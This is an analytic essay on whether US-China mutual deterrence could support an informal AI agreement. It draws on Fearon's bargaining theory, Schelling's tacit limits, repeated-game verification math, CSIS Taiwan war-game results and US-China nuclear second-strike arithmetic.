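# Whether the United States and China can keep a stable balance when neither expects to win a full-scale war, and whether that balance could hold an AI agreement

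## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and companies in the two countries build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The two governments disagree about Taiwan, trade, technology and military power in East Asia. They last fought a war against each other in Korea, before China had a nuclear bomb.

Political scientists explain much of the peace between such rivals by deterrence, which means keeping a rival from acting by making it expect that the cost will exceed the gain. If deterrence works in both directions, neither government will start a full-scale war: a war in which both states commit most of their forces and nuclear use is possible. (A blockade, a raid or a cyberattack falls short of that.) The same mutual caution might also let the two governments keep smaller agreements that no court or world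 government could enforce, and an agreement on AI might be one of them. The argument for this has five steps:

1. Each side expects that a full-scale war would bring it no acceptable victory.
2. Each side therefore prefers restraint to war.
3. Two sides that both prefer restraint can settle on limits without a binding treaty.
4. Such a limit can cover AI.
5. Each side keeps to the limit because it fears what would follow a breach.

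Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones hold. A government that doubts it can win a war may still attack because it expects to be weaker in a few years. Two governments may limit their missiles yet fail to limit AI, because satellites can photograph missile silos but not computer programs.

Nine cases test the argument. Step 1, on what each side expects of war, depends on the prospects in a war over Taiwan and on the US-Chinese nuclear balance. Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 tests step 2, since it shows what a government with poor prospects of victory may do. Three cases bear on whether limits can hold without a binding treaty: the halt in nuclear test explosions since 1996, the Soviet and American limits on strategic arms, and the recent truce over chips and rare earths. The arms limits and the truce also bear on step 5, because in both cases governments had to decide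 how to answer a suspected breach. The evidence on step 4 is what Washington and Beijing have so far agreed about AI. Two proposals test steps 4 and 5 together. In one, states would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, and in the other, two powers would lead a halt to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields.

### The bargaining range

The move from step 1 to step 2 needs some theory, because governments have always known that war is expensive and have fought anyway. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked how that can happen when the leaders on both sides are rational. Whatever settlement a war ends in, both sides would have done better to accept it beforehand, without fighting. An explanation of a war therefore has to show both a conflict of interest and what kept the two governments from reaching a settlement without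 fighting.

In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as territory. A's share can be anything from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). If the states fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. War also costs A c<sub>A</sub> and B c<sub>B</sub>, in the same units as the prize. A can expect p − c<sub>A</sub> from war, so it prefers any peaceful share larger than that. B can expect 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>, so it prefers peace as long as A's share is below p + c<sub>B</sub>. Both states therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives A between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>, and these splits form the bargaining range. Because both costs are above zero, the range always exists, and its width is the sum of the two costs.

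Suppose that A's chance of winning is 0.5 and that war costs each side 0.2. Then both sides do better with any split that gives A between 0.3 and 0.7 than with war. Fearon gives an example with the same proportions. Two people are dividing $100, and each can instead pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both are better off with any peaceful split that gives each more than $30.

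Fearon measures the cost of war relative to the value a state places on the prize. A state that cares little about the prize therefore has a high cost of war even if it would suffer little damage, while a state that cares intensely has a low one. Two governments that would each lose the same fleet can thus have very different costs of war.

Disagreement about who would win can leave no split that both sides prefer to war. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, B puts A's chance at only 0.3, and war costs each side 0.2. A expects 0.6 from war and won't accept less. B expects to win with probability 0.7, so it values war at 0.5 and won't concede more than 0.5, which is less than A demands. In general, the range of acceptable splits disappears when the gap between the two estimates (here 0.5) is larger than the two sides' combined costs (here 0.4).

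Step 1 assumes instead that both sides are pessimistic about war. If State A puts its own chance of winning at 0.3 and State B puts A's chance at 0.7, A would settle for as little as 0.1 and B would concede as much as 0.9. The range of settlements both would accept is twice as wide as when they agreed on even odds. Shared pessimism about war therefore supports step 2 quite strongly, at least in the model.

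Pessimism does not determine where in that wide range the two sides will end up. Fearon also considers a version in which A can seize a share and leave B to choose between giving way and fighting. If A knows B's costs, it does best to take as much as it can without making B fight. With even odds and a cost to B of 0.2, A takes 0.7 and B lets it. If war would cost B 0.5, A can take practically the whole prize. A government that makes its dread of war too plain therefore invites its rival to seize more, which is a weakness in any peace that rests on dread.

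### Why two governments can miss the bargain

Fearon found two persuasive reasons why rational states fail to reach a settlement inside the range, and a third that he thought weaker.

The most familiar of them is private information. Each government knows things about its forces and its resolve that the other does not, and each has a motive to exaggerate. Fearon's example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Jagow, had told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Russian warning was true but had little effect in Berlin, because Russia would have issued the same warning if it had meant to back down.

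The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows the same problem with estimates of strength. Russian leaders felt almost certain of victory, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50 percent if it attacked at once. Those estimates add up to nearly 150 percent, when consistent ones would add up to 100. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved, but it could not correct the Russian error. The Russians would not have believed Japan's claims without proof, and proving them would have meant revealing the plans on which Japan's chances depended. Governments can make such claims more credible through expensive steps such as mobilising troops or stationing them abroad, but Fearon points out that these signals can themselves raise the risk of war.

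The other persuasive reason is the commitment problem, which arises because a state that is gaining power cannot credibly promise not to use it later. A declining state may therefore launch a preventive attack, fighting now because it expects to be weaker later. Japan in 1941, discussed later, is an example.

A related problem arises when the side that attacks first gains a large advantage. Suppose that A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.25 if B does, and that each side still loses 0.2 by fighting. A then needs a share of at least 0.55 to refrain from attacking, but B will concede at most 0.45. Even if they agree on these odds, there is no peaceful split that both would keep to. Nuclear forces that can survive a first attack and strike back remove much of the temptation to attack first. Fearon doubted that leaders had ever faced the problem in its pure form, even in 1914.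 He thought a first-strike advantage mostly narrows the range of splits both sides would accept, which makes the other causes of war more dangerous.

Indivisible stakes, such as the throne of Spain, which two princes cannot share, are the weaker reason for war. States can usually add money or other issues to a deal, or take turns, and Fearon suspected that domestic politics prevents such compromises more often than the nature of the prize does. Powell (2006) argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. Two states could always draw lots for the prize and avoid the losses of war, but the loser of the draw would still have reason to fight.

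Even a complete account of these reasons would not let anyone predict a particular war. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compared explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If he is right, steps 1 and 2 can at best show that full-scale war between the United States and China is improbable.

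### How rivals settle on a limit without a treaty

Step 3 concerns informal limits, which are restraints that two rivals observe without a binding treaty in force because each expects the other to answer a breach. The classic account of how such limits arise is in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960. In it, the economist Thomas Schelling described small experiments in which people had to coordinate without speaking. He asked forty people to each claim a share of $100, knowing that they and another player would both get nothing if their two claims added up to more than $100. Thirty-six wrote down $50. In another game, two commanders each had to draw a line on a map to mark how far their troops should advance, and they would clash unless the lines matched. Most players chose the river, and the fifteen who didn't drew fourteen different lines.

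Schelling concluded that people in this position look for a conspicuous point that each expects the other to notice. The point need not be fair, and in his games the player it disadvantaged often accepted it. Armies can use such points too. Troops who fall back to a river can make a stand there because the enemy has a reason to expect them to stop. If they retreat a mile past the river, the enemy has no obvious place to expect them to stop.

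Schelling concluded from this that the terms of a tacit agreement must differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. In the Second World War, Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield. A rule of "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, while "no gas" needed no explanation. In Korea, the limit was the distinction between atomic weapons and all others. In Indochina, the United States sent the French equipment but no soldiers, and Schelling thought a small contingent of ground troops would have been a much less believable limit than none.

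The experiments are weak evidence about governments because they involved only a few dozen people filling in questionnaires with little or nothing at stake. Schelling considered the facts of Korea and poison gas more persuasive than his own theorising. He claimed only that we can tell where rivals are likely to find a limit, not how often they succeed in finding one.

Schelling's reasoning is a useful but discouraging guide for AI. A complete ban, such as one on letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons, is the kind of all-or-nothing limit he thought stable. A ceiling on the computing power a company may use to train a system is not, because no number stands out from those just above and below it. Governments could still choose a number, but they would have to talk to each other and write it down.

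Governments that do talk often make an informal agreement instead of a treaty. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, gave four reasons. An informal agreement spares leaders a formal and visible pledge, and it avoids the political obstacles of ratification. Leaders can also conclude it quickly and quietly, and change or drop it later. Informal agreements can cover major issues, as when the United States and the Soviet Union used one to end the Cuban missile crisis.

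The same qualities make informal agreements weaker. States sign treaties partly to stake their reputation on keeping them, and they stake less on an informal promise. The legal scholar Guzman found it puzzling that states so often choose non-binding forms or leave out monitoring, when both choices make their promises less credible. Informal deals also tend to be vague about what counts as a breach. Lipson's example is the understanding between the American and Israeli intelligence services, which exchange information and also spy on each other. Neither can say exactly where tolerable spying ends. He was also sceptical of the general principles that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1972, which were worded so loosely that the United States seemed to endorse Soviet views it did not hold. A vague text can leave two governments with different ideas of what they promised, and each may then sincerely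 accuse the other of cheating.

### What keeps a limit in place

Step 5 requires that two rivals have a reason to keep to a limit once they have found it. The usual reason is that they will meet again. Suppose time is divided into periods, such as months or years. In each period, a state receives a payoff of R if both sides hold back, P if both breach the limit, and T if it cheats while the other holds back, where T is larger than R and R is larger than P. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next period compared with the present one. Let n be the detection delay, the number of periods before the other side learns of a breach. Once it learns, it abandons the limit too, for good.

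A state that holds back forever collects R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − d) today. A cheat collects T for n periods and P ever after, which is worth [T(1 − d^n) + P·d^n]/(1 − d). Comparing the two gives the condition under which restraint pays at least as well as cheating:

**d^n ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**

If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If the victim discovers a breach after one period, restraint holds as long as d is at least 0.5, which even a rather impatient government could manage. If discovery takes four periods, d must be at least 0.84, and if it takes twelve, about 0.94. A state with d = 0.9 will keep to the limit when the delay is six periods but cheat when it is seven. This is why verification, or checking that the other party is keeping an agreement, matters so much even when nobody can enforce the agreement.

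A larger prize for cheating raises the minimum d, as slower detection does. If T rises from 5 to 9, the state must have a d of at least 0.75 with a delay of one period and 0.93 with a delay of four. The value of d depends on more than patience, because a leader who expects to lose office soon, or who believes that the rivalry will be settled within a few years, has less reason to care about later periods.

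The formula assumes that the punishment for a breach never ends, which favors the argument because a milder punishment would deter less. But permanent punishment is dangerous when the evidence is ambiguous, since a single false alarm would destroy the limit.

The calculation also depends on the cheated side still being able to punish the cheater. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Even if they expect to live in the same town for decades, this does not deter either of them, because the one who is shot would be dead and unable to retaliate.

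To include this in the formula, let q be the probability that the victim can still retaliate on discovering the breach, and suppose that the cheat otherwise keeps collecting T. The condition becomes q·d^n ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the original payoffs, q must be at least one half even if detection is instant and both governments are perfectly patient. An AI agreement would be in serious trouble if a secret breach could bring a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in power so large that the rival can no longer resist or retaliate, because with q near zero no amount of patience would satisfy the condition. Nobody knows whether AI can bring such a lead, but a government that thinks it likely has a reason to cheat and to suspect its rival of cheating.

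### The stability-instability paradox

In the argument so far, the only alternative to a peaceful settlement is war. Real rivals also have many smaller ways to hurt each other, and fear of a full-scale war may make these more attractive.

Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* defines strategic stability as a condition in which neither side has an incentive to launch a nuclear first strike in a crisis or to expand its nuclear arms. During the Cold War, strategists came to think that this stability rested on mutual vulnerability, in which each side can destroy much of the other even after being struck first. The stability-instability paradox is the claim that when all-out war is unthinkable, smaller attacks become safer to try.

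The argument is that if neither side can disarm the other, a government that answers a small attack with nuclear weapons brings about its own destruction. Its rival knows this and does not believe a threat to do so. Nuclear weapons then deter only nuclear attack, and below that level the side with the stronger conventional forces can do much as it likes. This is why the growth of the Soviet nuclear arsenal alarmed Western planners in the early Cold War, when NATO relied on American nuclear threats to hold back larger Soviet-led armies.

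The political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the best-known statement of the stability-instability paradox in 1965. According to Trager's *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024), Snyder did not use that name, and the British writer Basil Liddell Hart had already set out the idea in 1956. Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia* quotes Snyder on the "range of minor ventures" that Moscow could undertake with impunity. Scholars still disagree about how the paradox works and what it leads to. Kurita argues that in today's nuclear rivalries it can embolden states with weaker conventional forces that want to change the status quo, whereas Snyder had the stronger side in mind.

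How much the paradox matters depends on how confident leaders are that they can contain a fight, because a leader who fears that a skirmish will grow has good reason to avoid it. In *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox*, Hiim and Tunsjø (2025) compare maritime East Asia with Cold War Europe and judge a limited war more likely in East Asia. They explain in *The Geography of a U.S.-China War* that Central Europe was crowded with cities and military targets, and neither alliance believed that a war there would stay limited. At sea, the United States and China could more easily agree tacitly on where to stop.

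This finding is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes to build on Schelling, because a conspicuous boundary that helps contain a war also makes the war less frightening to start. But it is a judgement based on geography and deterrence theory, and no one can check it against past cases because nuclear powers have never fought a war at sea.

The paradox also exposes a gap between step 2 and step 5. Mutual fear of war can make two governments willing to talk about AI limits, but it does not supply the penalty that keeps those limits in place. If Beijing or Washington discovered that the other had secretly breached an AI agreement, it could not credibly threaten a full-scale war over a data centre, for the same reason that both avoid such a war. The penalty would have to be smaller and more believable, such as a breach in return, a cut in trade or an act of sabotage.

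### Unwinnable, too costly, unlikely

People who say that neither country would "win" a war often confuse three beliefs: that a war is unwinnable, that it is too costly, and that it is unlikely. In Fearon's terms, the first concerns p, the chance of getting what one fights for, and the second concerns c, the cost of fighting. The third is a forecast of what both governments will do, and is not itself a reason to fight or not to fight.

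Whether a government expects to win a war and whether it thinks the war is worth fighting are separate questions. A government that puts its chance of victory at 0.9 and its losses from fighting at 0.95 will hold back, even though it expects to win. A government with a chance of only 0.1 and losses of 0.02 still values war at 0.08, and it will fight if peace leaves it with less than that. The phrase "no acceptable victory" in step 1 covers both the unwinnable war and the war whose losses would be too great. The difference matters because new weapons might change either the odds of victory or the expected losses without changing the other.

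Believing that war is unlikely can even make leaders less restrained. A leader who is confident that the other side will always back down has less reason to be careful, and if both leaders feel this way, they may push into a crisis that neither expected. A survey in which experts rate a war over Taiwan as improbable is therefore weak evidence for step 1. A war game in which both fleets suffer terrible losses is better evidence because it concerns costs, but it reflects the assumptions of its designers and players, whereas step 1 is about what the leaders in Washington and Beijing believe.

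## A war over Taiwan: what each side expects

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23 million people that the Chinese government claims as part of China. Beijing would rather gain control of the island without fighting, but it threatens to use force if necessary. No treaty obliges the United States to defend Taiwan, and the United States has long left open whether it would do so. Even so, American defence officials treat a Chinese invasion as the main war their forces must prepare for. If step 1 of the argument is right, neither government should expect an acceptable victory in that war.

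Outsiders cannot directly observe how each government expects a war to go. Analysts can calculate how it might go, but leaders may believe something else. Officials discuss the prospects in public, but they often have a motive to sound confident or alarmed. Military purchases show what a government wants to be able to do, but it may not be able to do it yet.

### An invasion played 24 times

The most detailed public calculation is *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington. It describes a war game about a Chinese invasion in 2026. The designers ran the game 24 times, and most runs covered about three weeks of fighting. They based some rules on history, using the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands to estimate China's capacity to land troops. They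 based others on weapons data, such as the rule that a ship's defensive missile had a 0.7 chance of stopping an incoming missile. Ships fired two at each incoming missile, which raised the chance to 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.91.

The researchers scored each run by whether Taiwan kept its autonomy, regardless of losses. In Fearon's terms, the score measures p, the probability of winning, and leaves out c, the losses from fighting.

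Every invasion began with a bombardment that destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours. Chinese ships then surrounded the island, and Chinese troops always managed to land but were hard to supply. Until they captured a working port or airfield, they depended on landing ships, which American submarines and aircraft kept sinking. In the base scenario, which used the assumptions the researchers thought most likely, China lost at least 90 percent of those ships. It was left with about 30,000 troops ashore, holding 7 percent of the island, and could supply them only by air.

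Cancian and colleagues also ran scenarios whose assumptions favoured one side. The table gives average losses of combat aircraft and ships in each group of runs.

| Scenario | Result | US losses | Japanese losses | Chinese losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (3 runs) | Two decisive Chinese defeats, one stalemate going against China | 270 aircraft, 17 ships | 112 aircraft, 26 ships | 155 aircraft, 138 ships |
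| Favourable to China (18 or 19 runs; the researchers give both figures) | Mostly stalemates, three decisive Chinese defeats, no clear Chinese victory | 484 aircraft, 14 ships | 161 aircraft, 14 ships | 327 aircraft, 113 ships |
| Favourable to the US side (2 runs) | Two decisive Chinese defeats | 200 aircraft, 8 ships | 90 aircraft, 16 ships | 18 aircraft, 129 ships |

The United States lost two aircraft carriers in every base run. About 90 percent of the aircraft that the United States and its partners lost were parked on crowded airfields when Chinese missiles hit them. In three weeks, American forces suffered about half as many casualties as in 20 years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan. About 10,000 Chinese died in the base scenario, most of them soldiers whose ships sank, and most of the 30,000 Chinese troops left on the island would probably have been captured. Taiwan kept its autonomy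 but had no electricity or basic services.

China won in two extreme scenarios. In one, the United States stayed out, and Chinese forces took Taipei after ten weeks, suffering about 70,000 casualties in ground combat. In the other, Japan refused to let American aircraft use its bases, and American bombers played no part. The United States lost four carriers and 43 cruisers and destroyers without saving the island.

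### How far to trust the result

The outcome depends heavily on missiles. In each base run, the United States fired its entire global stock of its best long-range anti-ship missile, about 450 of them, within a week. A real president might want to hold some back for other dangers. The base scenario also assumes that a more plentiful missile, built to hit targets on land, has a modest ability to hit ships. The researchers were unsure of this, so they removed that ability in all the runs that favoured China. Those wars lasted longer, and most were undecided when play ended.

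The base scenario also makes an optimistic assumption about ship defences. Only about 6 or 7 percent of anti-ship missiles hit their targets, compared with 27 percent historically against ships that were alert and defending themselves. Using the historical rate would make things worse for China, because an invasion fleet exposes far more ships to attack.

American officials may be less optimistic than these results suggest, especially a president who has heard mainly about the Pentagon's secret war games. Public accounts of those games describe heavy American losses and bad outcomes. Cancian and colleagues could only guess why the results differ. They suggested that secret games rely more on weapons data than on the history of landings, that many cover only the first few days, when the defenders are weakest, and that some designers set out to expose American weaknesses. These reasons are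 plausible, but they come from researchers defending their own model.

For the United States, the public war game supports step 1 mainly because of the likely losses. The United States achieves its aim in most runs, but few presidents would call losing two carriers and hundreds of aircraft in three weeks an acceptable victory. China is likely to fail and to suffer heavy losses as long as the United States and Japan fight.

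The same losses could also weaken deterrence. The researchers warned that China might risk an invasion if it believed that the United States would not accept such losses to defend Taiwan. In Fearon's model, a state can likewise weaken deterrence by showing too plainly that it dreads war.

### Two official American accounts

The best public evidence on what Chinese officials believe comes from American intelligence agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026), which oversees them, judged in its annual threat assessment in March that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. It reported that Chinese officials recognise that a landing would be extremely difficult and carry "a high risk of failure", especially if the United States intervened. It added that a long war between the United States and China could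 bring "unprecedented economic costs" to both countries and to the world economy.

Three months earlier, the Pentagon's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) on Chinese military power gave a different assessment. It described three goals that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), must meet by 2027. As Deseret News (2026) quotes them, these are a "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan, a "strategic counterbalance" against the United States in nuclear and other fields, and "strategic deterrence and control" of other countries in the region. The Pentagon took this to mean that Beijing thinks its forces will be capable of winning a war over the island before 2028, The Washington Times (2025) reported. According to Focus Taiwan's *China may see full attack as best unification option* (2025), the Pentagon also thought Beijing could eventually come to see a full invasion as the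 only "prudent" route to unification.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Leaders can order their armed forces to be able to win by 2027 without having decided to attack. They can also think an invasion would probably fail now and work hard to change that. Many people in Washington had nevertheless read 2027 as a date for war, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the new assessment contradicts that reading.

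But the 2027 goal could undermine step 1 in the longer run. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks (2026), China aims to be able to win a war at an acceptable cost even if the United States takes part. If the PLA reached that standard and Chinese leaders believed it had, they would no longer hold the belief on which the argument rests. The intelligence agencies call the PLA's progress towards the capabilities it would need "steady but uneven". Erickson (2025), summarising the Pentagon's findings, notes that this progress has continued even though Beijing has removed many senior officers and heads of defence firms.

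Critics think the intelligence agencies understated the danger. The Washington Times (2026) complained that they played down Chinese drills which an American commander had called rehearsals for an invasion. A commentary for the Prospect Foundation, a research institute in Taiwan, objected that the public assessment considered only an invasion, although Beijing has other military options. The assessment also suited the president, who, according to Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026), had played down the risk of Chinese military action during his term. That is a reason to treat the assessment with some caution, though a landing would be difficult whoever was president.

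American officials say less about their own prospects. They describe a war that would hurt the United States badly, but they don't concede that it would lose. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s annual report on China prioritizes ‘deterrence’ over ‘confrontation’*, the Pentagon restated President Trump's National Security Strategy, saying that the United States does not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate" China and wants only to stop any country from dominating the region. It wants American forces to be so strong that nobody considers aggression. A government could adopt this policy of deterrence whether it expected to win a war or feared losing one. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reported that the Pentagon also described the American homeland as "increasingly vulnerable" to Chinese weapons. The intelligence agencies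 expected Chinese cyberattacks to cause "significant but recoverable" disruption to American transport.

### What Beijing says and buys

Beijing's view of its odds is hard to judge from its public statements. A foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, responded to the American assessment by saying that Taiwan was China's "internal affair", according to AFP's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report* (2026). Beijing also told Washington to "stop hyping" China as a threat, the Taipei Times (2026) reported.

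Even a confident statement from Beijing would prove little about whether it expects to win. Beijing uses the threat of force to discourage Taiwan from declaring independence, and admitting that it would probably lose would make that threat useless. It would therefore sound confident whether it expected to win or lose. Fearon found this problem of private information in the Russian warnings of 1914.

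China's purchases are harder to fake. The Prospect Foundation commentary cites a new type of amphibious assault ship, the *Sichuan*, which the Chinese navy expects to receive in 2027, and estimates that put Chinese military spending in 2024 at about $450 billion. No government builds such a ship unless it wants at least the option of a landing. But the ship would also make a threat more believable even if China never attacked, so the purchases do not show whether Beijing means to invade.

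On balance, the evidence suggests that Chinese leaders do not now expect an acceptable victory if the United States fights. That condition is the weak point in step 1. The intelligence agencies list American intervention among the things Beijing will weigh, along with the PLA's readiness and politics in Taiwan. Suppose, for illustration, that Beijing puts its chance of winning at 0.2 against the United States and 0.9 against Taiwan alone. If it puts the probability of American intervention at 0.8, its overall chance of winning is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.34. If it lowers that probability to 0.3, its overall chance rises to 0.69 with the same forces on both sides, so Beijing can lose its pessimism much faster than either side can change its navy.

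### Smaller moves and how they grow

The United States and China could fight a smaller war even if neither expects to win a full-scale one. Sun (2026), in *China–US Relations After Trump’s Beijing Visit*, argues that nuclear deterrence now serves mainly as a buffer against full-scale military confrontation, and that nuclear powers can still fight limited conflicts below that level, a pattern known as the stability-instability paradox. Beijing could test this in several ways over Taiwan.

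China's mildest option is a quarantine, in which its coast guard stops and searches ships bound for Taiwan and Beijing presents this as law enforcement. China could also seize one of the outlying islands that Taiwan governs, or use its armed forces to blockade Taiwan and cut off its trade. Speakers at CSIS's *Report Launch* placed a blockade between economic pressure and invasion. Chinese military planners have considered one. When CSIS announced *Lights Out?* (2025), it noted that a "joint blockade campaign" is among the five types of joint campaign in Chinese doctrinal writing. In 2022, after the speaker of the American House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China fired missiles that landed around the island.

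A blockade appeals to a cautious Chinese government because it could force Taiwan to negotiate without China landing troops. It also leaves the next decision to Taiwan and the United States. If Chinese ships turn back a gas tanker, the two governments must either accept this or send warships to escort the next one, and the escort's commander may then have to fire first. Beijing can hope that Washington will not risk a nuclear war over gas shipments.

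*Lights Out?*, by Cancian and Heginbotham, published by CSIS in July 2025, reports the results of 26 war games simulating a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Each game covered 20 weeks, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). The designers varied the severity of China's actions, from coast guard searches to missile attacks on American and Japanese bases. They found that Taiwan's electricity production might fall to 20 percent of its earlier level. At that point all manufacturing would stop, including that of the computer chips on which the United States and much of the world depend.

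Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025) reported that at the higher levels of violence in the wargames, the United States lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, and China's losses were often greater. The teams on both sides were mostly reluctant to escalate but did so anyway. Cancian and Heginbotham concluded that any blockade creates pressures that are hard to contain and could lead to a large-scale war.

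The behaviour of those teams is a problem for step 2, the inference that a side expecting a bad war will choose restraint. Each team preferred a limited conflict but also had to respond to the other's last move. A blockade makes this worse because, as fuel and electricity run out, Taiwan and its partners have to act or give in, and China has to respond to each convoy that gets through. However, the players were not heads of government, and their own cities were not at risk. Real leaders might stop sooner, particularly if they faced a nuclear threat.

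The same finding partly resolves the paradox. If Beijing expects a blockade to grow into the war it wants to avoid, its fear of that war should discourage the blockade too. The paradox applies only if Chinese leaders believe they can control what follows a blockade. Hiim and Tunsjø's argument that limits are easier to find at sea suggests why they might believe this. But a blockade of Taiwan has no natural stopping point. China could search a few ships or many, and Schelling thought such differences of degree made poor limits.

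An outlying island would be a more obvious stopping place, since everyone could see that China had taken it and halted. But China would gain little, because Taiwan's government would still be in Taipei and would have a strong reason to arm and to seek closer ties with Washington. If Taiwan tried to retake the island, or if Beijing used it to demand concessions on the main island, the fight would spread beyond the clear limit that had made seizing the island look safe.

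### Fighting without expecting to win

A leader may also start a full-scale war while expecting to lose it. Chinese leaders tie unification to the "national rejuvenation" they have promised by 2049. If they thought Taiwan was about to separate permanently, they might prefer a poor chance of preventing it to no chance. Japan's leaders reasoned somewhat like this in 1941.

Fearon's model shows when this would be rational. Suppose control of Taiwan is worth 1 to Beijing, which puts its chance of winning at 0.3 and its losses from fighting at 0.2. War is then worth 0.1. Peace preserves some hope of gaining the island later, and if Beijing values that hope at 0.25, it waits. If a declaration of independence cut that value to 0.05, Beijing would do better to fight, even though it would probably lose.

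The counterargument is that the status quo still offers both sides more than war does. Taiwan already has the autonomy that Washington would be fighting to preserve. China keeps its economy, its claim to Taiwan and the possibility of unification by other means. A failed invasion could destroy that possibility, and Cancian and colleagues thought it might destabilise Communist Party rule. A leader who fears losing power at home has reason to avoid an invasion that will probably fail, unless he thinks he would lose power sooner by doing nothing.

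This reply is convincing as long as Beijing values the status quo, which the two presidents spent part of 2026 trying to protect. CFR's *Trump Wraps China Visit* (2026) reports that after their May summit in Beijing, Trump said Xi Jinping did not want "a fight for independence" because it would lead to a strong confrontation, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called American policy on Taiwan "unchanged". When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan. According to the Chinese account in the Global Times (2026), Trump answered that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, said in the same newspaper that the matter "bears directly on strategic stability".

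Such assurances make war less attractive to China by preserving its hope of peaceful unification. They can also make war more attractive if Beijing takes them as a sign that the United States would stay out, because it would then think it more likely to win. Trump's sentence leaves open whether American forces would defend the island. It does not bind the next president, and Taiwan's voters had no part in it.

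The Office of the Director of National Intelligence judged that Chinese leaders reduce tension with Washington partly to "buy time to strengthen" China's position. A government that expects better odds later has a good reason to postpone a war, and this has probably helped to keep the peace. But that reason lasts only until Beijing thinks its forces are ready or begins to doubt that waiting still helps. Washington can see this, and because of the commitment problem, no Chinese promise can fully reassure it. It therefore arms Taiwan and strengthens its own forces in the region. Beijing may then conclude that waiting no longer improves its odds.

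## The nuclear balance between the United States and China

The losses in the war games over Taiwan came from conventional weapons. A nuclear war could kill more Americans in a day than all past US wars combined, and American missiles could do at least as much harm to China. This threat is the strongest support for step 1, the claim that neither side expects an acceptable victory. It depends on each side being able to launch a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation with the weapons that survive an enemy's first attack. A country that could destroy nearly all of its rival's warheads before launch, and shoot down the rest, might win a nuclear war.

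### How many warheads would get through

If China had 400 warheads on missiles that can reach the United States, and an American first strike destroyed 95 percent of them, 20 would survive. If American defences stopped half of those, 10 would explode on American soil. In general, the expected number of detonations is N × s × g, where N is the number of warheads, s is the share that survives the first strike, and g is the share of survivors that gets past the defences.

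The figure of 400 is close to an estimate by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), who judge in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China may have over 300 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that can deliver over 400 warheads. The two rates are only illustrative and favor the attacker, but ten detonations over large cities would still probably kill millions of people. The table shows the expected number of detonations at other rates.

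| Share of 400 warheads that survives | Half get through | One in 10 gets through | One in 100 gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (80 warheads) | 40 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 5% (20 warheads) | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1% (4 warheads) | 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

An average of less than one detonation still leaves a serious risk. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others, the chance that at least one explodes is 1 − (1 − s·g)<sup>N</sup>. If 1 percent survive and one in ten of those get through, that chance is 33 percent. If defences stopped half the survivors, the United States would have to destroy all but one in 20,000 of the warheads it attacked to be 99 percent sure of suffering no detonation, which no military planner could promise.

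In practice, the warheads' fates are linked. A single mistake about where China hides its launchers could spare dozens of them, and a single successful attack on China's communications could stop many from launching. Suppose a strike has a 90 percent chance of destroying every warhead and a 10 percent chance of missing 200, of which 100 get through to the United States. On average 20 survive, as before, but a president who acted on these odds would be accepting a one in ten chance of losing the country's major cities.

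The example also assumes that China's warheads are on its missiles, but usually they are not. Kristensen (2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 were on missiles in January 2026, while China kept most of the others in storage. A surprise attack in peacetime might therefore be more effective than one during a crisis. Kristensen and colleagues think a surprise attack is unlikely, because rising tension would give China time to fit the warheads. They also think no attacker could find every launcher in the tunnels China has dug across its mountains. But fitting warheads in a crisis could look to Washington like preparation for an attack.

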